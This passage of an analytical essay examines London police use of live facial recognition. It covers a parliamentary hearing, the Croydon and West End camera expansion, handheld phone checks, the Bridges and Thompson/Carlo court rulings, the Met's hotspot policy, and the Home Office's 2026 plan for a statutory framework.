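Under these rules, officers in Croydon in December 2023 might have been allowed to search for the rape suspect. They could not have searched for the man who had failed to appear in court over a traffic offence, or for people suspected of fraud or criminal damage. The Act also requires the police to target specific individuals, so a watchlist based on categories of people would be very hard to justify. Yeung said the Act would "basically ban" LFR, which is too strong for the technology as a whole but about right for the way the Met uses it.

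The EU's approach also has a drawback. More than half of the Met's LFR arrests in the year to September 2025 were of people wanted by the courts, and police in an EU country could not have used live scanning to find many of them. The committee showed that Britain had chosen differently from its neighbours, and it had good reason to ask ministers why, but the comparison does not establish which choice is better.

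### From vans to lampposts

Filkin also asked about the future, when he expected the police to be able to connect many cameras to a large database and search all of London for a suspect almost at once. Yeung said this was already technically possible. She likened it to a move from line fishing to deep ocean trawling, a comparison she borrowed from a former biometrics commissioner.

Chiswick replied that the Met would have to show that such a search was necessary and proportionate. She added that London's existing cameras were mostly too high to get a good view of a face, and that an officer had to be nearby to respond to each alert. "It simply does not work as a set-up," she said. Filkin called this "very optimistic". Travis was more cautious, calling the move from a vehicle to fixed infrastructure "a big step" that would need clear direction. The committee warned the Home Secretary that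 forces might soon be able to link cameras across an area the size of Greater London, and that nothing was in place to regulate this.

The Met took part of that step less than two years later. From October 2025 to March 2026, it used cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture at each end of Croydon's high street, and staff monitored the pictures remotely. Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past and officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, with one false alert. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 100 hours in total, or roughly four hours per operation.

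The arrest figures are impressive, but the Met's claims about crime are less well supported. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and Chiswick said the public could "see the difference". The Government had told the committee to judge LFR partly by its ability to deter crime, so the committee needed evidence of this kind. But without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to about 100 hours of scanning. Crime might have fallen anyway, or other police work in Croydon might have reduced it.

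Partway through the Croydon pilot, the Met said in *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* that it had "currently no plans" to extend it to other areas. By June 2026 it planned to put cameras in the West End and Soho by December, and across more of London from 2027. Its announcement, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, explains that officers will be able to move the cameras as crime patterns change. It does not list streets, though the West End includes Oxford Street. A group representing local businesses was exploring ways to help fund the scheme.

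Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, reported that dozens of cameras would scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. The Met scanned about 300,000 in all of 2023. If Foot's figure is right, the new cameras could match that year's total in a day or two.

The Met's new cameras in Croydon are still not the network Filkin described. The Met says it switches them on only during a deployment, with officers on the street. Chiswick's objection to using existing CCTV still holds, but her answer dealt only with the cameras London already had, and the Met avoided the problem by installing new ones at a suitable height.

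The need for officers nearby is a stronger limit, but only if the police want to make an arrest. They could record where a person went without having officers on the street. The West End scheme differs from a tracking network mainly because the Met chooses to run the cameras for a few hours at a time and delete the watchlist afterwards. Remote monitoring has also weakened one of the safeguards Chiswick and Travis described. They had stressed that the system was closed, and Travis had warned that connecting it to camera networks would make security far more complicated.

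### Facial recognition on officers' phones

The Met has since also begun trialling operator-initiated facial recognition, the kind of on-the-spot phone check that Chiswick described to MPs in 2023. The Mayor of London confirmed the trial in February 2026, when, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026), the Met still stated on its website that it did not use the technology. By November, 100 officers were trying it on London's streets.

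Officers using handheld facial recognition check one person at a time, so it is not LFR. The Mayor argues that it lets officers confirm someone's identity on the spot instead of taking them to a police station. A spokesperson told Hackney Citizen that officers would use it in a limited number of stops (*Met Police trialling use of handheld facial recognition technology, mayor confirms*). For someone the police would otherwise have arrested, a quick photograph is less intrusive than an arrest.

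The risk is that officers will also use it on people they would never have arrested. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that people do not generally have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law. The group also said that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of uses in South Wales, though they make up 7% of the population. That gap could partly reflect whom officers were already stopping, but because a phone makes each check easier, officers could then check the same people more often.

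Handheld checks could also turn into live scanning. Wilding and Dathan (2026), in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, found that at least one force had discussed running facial recognition on live video from officers' body cameras and using drones to identify people at protests. A body camera that compared every passing face with a watchlist would be LFR without the van or fixed location, and the officer wearing it would already be there to respond to an alert.

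## Whether the police have a legal basis

The Met had published a diagram of the laws it followed when using LFR, and Baroness Chakrabarti had a copy at the hearing. The diagram listed the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act. She told Chiswick that these Acts "do not create police powers of any kind; they constrain them", and asked what did give the police the power to scan a crowd.

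Chiswick told the committee that the Met relied mainly on common law, with "a complex patchwork" of other laws beneath it. She agreed that no statute specifically authorised live facial recognition, but said both judgments in *Bridges*, the case against South Wales Police, had found common law sufficient.

Chiswick's answer covered two separate legal questions: whether the police have the power to use LFR, and whether their rules for using it are clear enough to be "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires of any interference with private life. She was right about the power, but she did not mention that the police had lost *Bridges* on the clarity of their rules. Whether Parliament should also legislate is a political question, since a lawful practice can still need better rules.

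### Where the power comes from

Police officers have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime. The courts let them collect and use information for that purpose, including photographs of people they don't suspect of anything. But they need a statute for what judges call "intrusive methods", such as entering a home or taking fingerprints. As Holgate and Farbey explain, the High Court applied this distinction to LFR in the first *Bridges* judgment, in 2019. It held that common law was enough, as it is for CCTV and number-plate cameras, because officers using LFR don't touch anyone or enter private property.

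Edward Bridges, the campaigner who brought the case, did not dispute this on appeal, and neither did the claimants who sued the Met in 2024. So only one of the two judgments Chiswick cited decided the point, but her conclusion was correct.

The distinction still fits LFR awkwardly. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal noted that face data differs from fingerprints in an important way, because police can collect it on a mass scale, without force and without people's cooperation or knowledge. LFR does not need a statute because it involves no physical contact, but the lack of contact also lets police scan thousands of people in an afternoon. Parliament could decide to treat a face template more like a fingerprint, but judges applying the existing test had little reason to.

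### Why South Wales Police lost

Bridges, who lives in Cardiff and had the support of the campaign group Liberty, said the cameras had captured him twice, on a busy shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition three months later. One of the watchlists used on the shopping street contained 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime anywhere in its area. The system flagged ten people that day, two of them wrongly, and officers made two arrests.

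The High Court dismissed Bridges's whole claim. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020). *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition* (2020), by the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, calls the case the first in the world on police use of the technology.

The most important ground was that the force's use of LFR was not in accordance with the law. To meet that standard, rules must be public, clear enough for people to foresee broadly how the police will apply them, and tight enough that the outcome doesn't depend on what an officer wants. A force's own published policy can be enough, so the rules don't have to be in an Act.

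South Wales Police's policies allowed it to look for suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, which the court accepted as objective categories. But they also covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could include almost anyone of interest to the force. The policies contained no criteria for choosing a location. The court concluded that individual officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

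The force lost on data protection partly because its impact assessment had not dealt properly with the risks to people's rights that this wide discretion created. It also breached a separate duty on public bodies to consider how their practices may affect people of different races and sexes, because it had never satisfied itself, through its own checks or an independent test, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The court did not find that the software was biased.

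The committee's letter to the Home Secretary wrongly said the appeal was decided on a narrow equalities point, which weakened the committee's own case. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, lists all three failures, starting with legality. A force can deal with an equality failure by testing its software, as the Met later did with the National Physical Laboratory. Too much discretion over whom to look for and where is a much bigger problem, and it was close to the committee's own complaint.

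The police did win on proportionality on appeal. The court found that scanning had a negligible effect on a passer-by who wasn't on a watchlist, so it rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him was disproportionate. It added that scanning many other people did not give this effect more weight. That makes sense in a claim about one man's rights, but Yeung was worried about how all the scans together affect life in public, and a court that considers each passer-by separately will never give that combined effect much weight.

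The ruling also meant that forces could fix the legal problem by writing better policies, without waiting for an Act. This was the best argument available to Chiswick, and the Government made a similar one in March 2024, when it told the committee there was already a "comprehensive legal framework". Much of that framework consisted of rules the police had written for themselves, and the Met had decided to review its own rules eleven days before the Government replied.

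### The Met's new policy

Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped near London Bridge after a false alert, sued the Met in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The Met asked the court to pause the case while the force finished its review. The Met accepted that parts of its policy were unclear and could seem to allow more than the force intended. It published a new policy on 11 September and later paid Thompson a settlement. He and Carlo dropped their challenge to the old policy and challenged the new one instead.

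The High Court therefore never ruled on the policy the Met was using when Chiswick gave evidence to the peers. Holgate and Farbey noted that nobody had shown them any of it. Their judgment supports her general view that a force can regulate LFR through its own policy, but it can't show that the Met's December 2023 policy was good enough.

Under the new policy the Met may use LFR only for three purposes.

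| Purpose | Where the cameras can go | Whom the police can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Policing a hotspot | A small area with high or fast-rising crime, or where missing people are likely to be, and access routes within about 300 metres | In a crime hotspot: suspects in the area's main types of crime, suspects in serious crimes anywhere, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders and supervised dangerous offenders. In a missing person hotspot: missing people |
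| Protecting an event or critical infrastructure | In or near the site; for an event, only if intelligence points to a likely threat to public safety | Similar groups, plus people with terrorism or national security convictions |
| Acting on specific intelligence | Where the police believe a particular person is likely to be | Serious crime suspects, people wanted by the courts, supervised dangerous offenders, missing or vulnerable people and some victims of serious crime |

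A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. Chiswick explained in a witness statement that the Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened, and adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons.

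An authorising officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate, and must refuse it if the police could achieve the same aim less intrusively. Under the policy, the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. The Met has therefore told its officers to consider scale in a way that the Court of Appeal declined to.

These rules are far more specific than those in *Bridges*, but not much narrower than the practice Chiswick described to the peers. She had said that what counted as serious depended on the place, and the policy now puts much the same idea in writing. The crimes that can define a hotspot include theft, fraud and damage to property, as well as violence and sexual offences.

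### Why the challenge failed

Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met could still put its cameras almost anywhere busy. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated for them that 85% of the Met's area was in a crime hotspot or close enough to count as an access route. Chiswick replied that Utley had included the Thames, back gardens and other places where the police could not put a camera. According to the Met's analysis, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where it could use LFR covered 7.6%. Utley then counted only roads, paths and roadsides, and got 62%.

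Much of the gap comes from what each side measured. An area can qualify because crime is high or because it is rising fast, so nearly half of London could count as a hotspot if the two groups hardly overlap. The Met's 25% seems to come from a single combined score. Its 7.6% is a share of London's total area, including gardens and the river, so it is a poor guide to how many of the streets people walk down are open to the cameras.

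The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because the size of the area was irrelevant to the legal question. They were right that a rule can be both broad and clear. A rule allowing cameras within half a mile of any railway station would cover much of London, but officers would have little say over where it applied. Objecting to its breadth means arguing that it is disproportionate, which the claimants had chosen not to do.

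Chiswick also denied that the Met was simply looking for crowds. About 97 faces a minute had passed the camera at Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, compared with about nine at Thornton Heath, and both were crime hotspots. Busy places such as Knightsbridge and Tower Bridge did not qualify. The judges called these observations "powerful".

The claimants had a better point about "operational experience". Under the policy, the police can identify a hotspot from crime data, intelligence "and/or" their experience. The judges answered that "experience" meant the Met's institutional knowledge, not an officer's hunch, and that the area still had to rank in the top quarter. But it's hard to see how anyone could rank an area that precisely from experience alone. The grid makes this less of a problem in practice, though the policy doesn't require the Met to use it.

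The claimants also argued that the police could look for people with no connection to the area. The judges found that suspects in a hotspot's main types of crime were linked to the area, but the Met's barrister, Anya Proops, accepted that no link was necessary for people wanted by the courts, suspects in serious crimes or supervised dangerous offenders. People wanted by the courts are the largest group the Met arrests using LFR. The judges replied that including people with no link to the area on a watchlist did not intrude any further on innocent passers-by, and that it was not for them to decide whether this was effective policing.

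The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law, intervened in the case and urged the judges to reconsider how intrusive LFR was. It counted 130 deployments in the eight months after the new policy began, which scanned about 1.7 million people against watchlists averaging 15,537 images. In *Bridges*, South Wales Police had carried out about 50 deployments in two years, with lists of 400 to 800 people. The judges were not persuaded that the technology or anything else important had changed significantly. The basic process is the same, but the police now use it much more often and look for many more people each time.

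On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They found it "telling" that the claimants had not named any specific safeguard missing from the policy.

The Met won outright on whether its written rules are clear enough. The ruling does not establish that any particular deployment was justified, because the claimants did not argue proportionality. They also did not argue that the Met had breached its equality duty, and the judges called their submissions on discrimination "thin". The judges relied on Chiswick's unchallenged description of the National Physical Laboratory's study for the software's accuracy, since neither side had referred them to its text.

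The judges also did not rule on some of the Met's current practice. They agreed that coincidence could not easily explain why different deployments had watchlists of exactly the same size, but said this concerned how the Met applied its policy rather than the policy itself. They refused to consider the consequences of permanent cameras like those in Croydon, calling this speculation about the future, although those cameras had been in use for about three months by the hearing. Someone could still challenge a particular deployment on any of these points.

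### The plan for an Act

Rules in an Act aren't necessarily clear. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against British powers to stop and search people without suspicion, which Parliament had created in the Terrorism Act 2000. Officers could use them on a hunch. The Met's LFR policy has passed the same test, although it is not an Act.

The stronger reason to legislate is that the police can otherwise change the rules themselves. In July 2024 the Met raised its similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.62, and then to 0.64. This made false alerts less likely, but no Act stops the Met from lowering the threshold again, and the High Court said in 2019 that the law did not need to specify such settings. Other forces can also write policies that differ from the Met's. Yeung also worried that officers needed expertise in human rights law to apply the existing rules properly. The Met's policy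 now takes officers through the decision step by step, but it applies only in London.

Ministers came to favour legislation after the change of government in 2024. The Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) on 4 December 2025. In a statement the same day, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), the Government said it wanted to support the adoption of facial recognition "with a clearer legal framework". Two months later Sarah Jones, the policing minister, described the existing framework as "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand" in a letter that the Joint Committee on Human Rights quoted in *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

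That committee, made up of MPs and peers, asked in March 2026 whether wider use of LFR should wait for the new framework if the current one was so poor. The Government had already announced 40 more vans for town centres across England and Wales. The Government's argument for expanding first is stronger since the High Court's ruling, at least for forces whose rules are as detailed as the Met's. But it is hard to argue that the public can foresee how the police will use LFR when the minister finds the law difficult to understand.

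The Home Office had promised to respond to the consultation within 12 weeks, but did not respond until 4 November, almost nine months after it closed. The Home Office said in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) that it would introduce a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing watchdogs, check that forces were complying, and enforce standards.

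The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the same day, adds that the police would have to follow a statutory code of practice and use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias. In extreme cases the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. This is much closer to the "body with teeth" Chiswick had asked for, although a judge would decide whether to grant the injunction.

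The proposed limit on deployments looks weaker. The Home Office says the law will require LFR to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that the police use it only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". With about 18,000 people on a watchlist, that could be true of almost any busy street in London. In *Bridges*, the claimant's lawyers argued that the police should need reasonable suspicion or a real probability that the people on the list would be there, but the courts decided that the law did not require it. Parliament could choose that stricter test. If it enacts only the Home Office's summary, the Met's policy on hotspots will be more demanding than the statute.

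Many reactions were favourable. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, and the trade association techUK supported the plan. Liberty had already welcomed the commitment to legislate when it appeared in the King's Speech in May, but said the safeguards should have been in place before the cameras reached high streets. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) similarly criticised how far the technology had spread without specific legislation. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported that civil liberties groups called LFR "intrusive" and "indiscriminate".

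William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose role the new body would probably absorb, gave the most useful response. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he supported the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money. He had also noticed differences between forces at recent deployments he watched, a problem that had worried the peers nearly three years earlier.

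The Government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, but had not yet introduced it when Webster made his statement on 17 November. Eight days later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including LFR (*New inquiry*, 2026).
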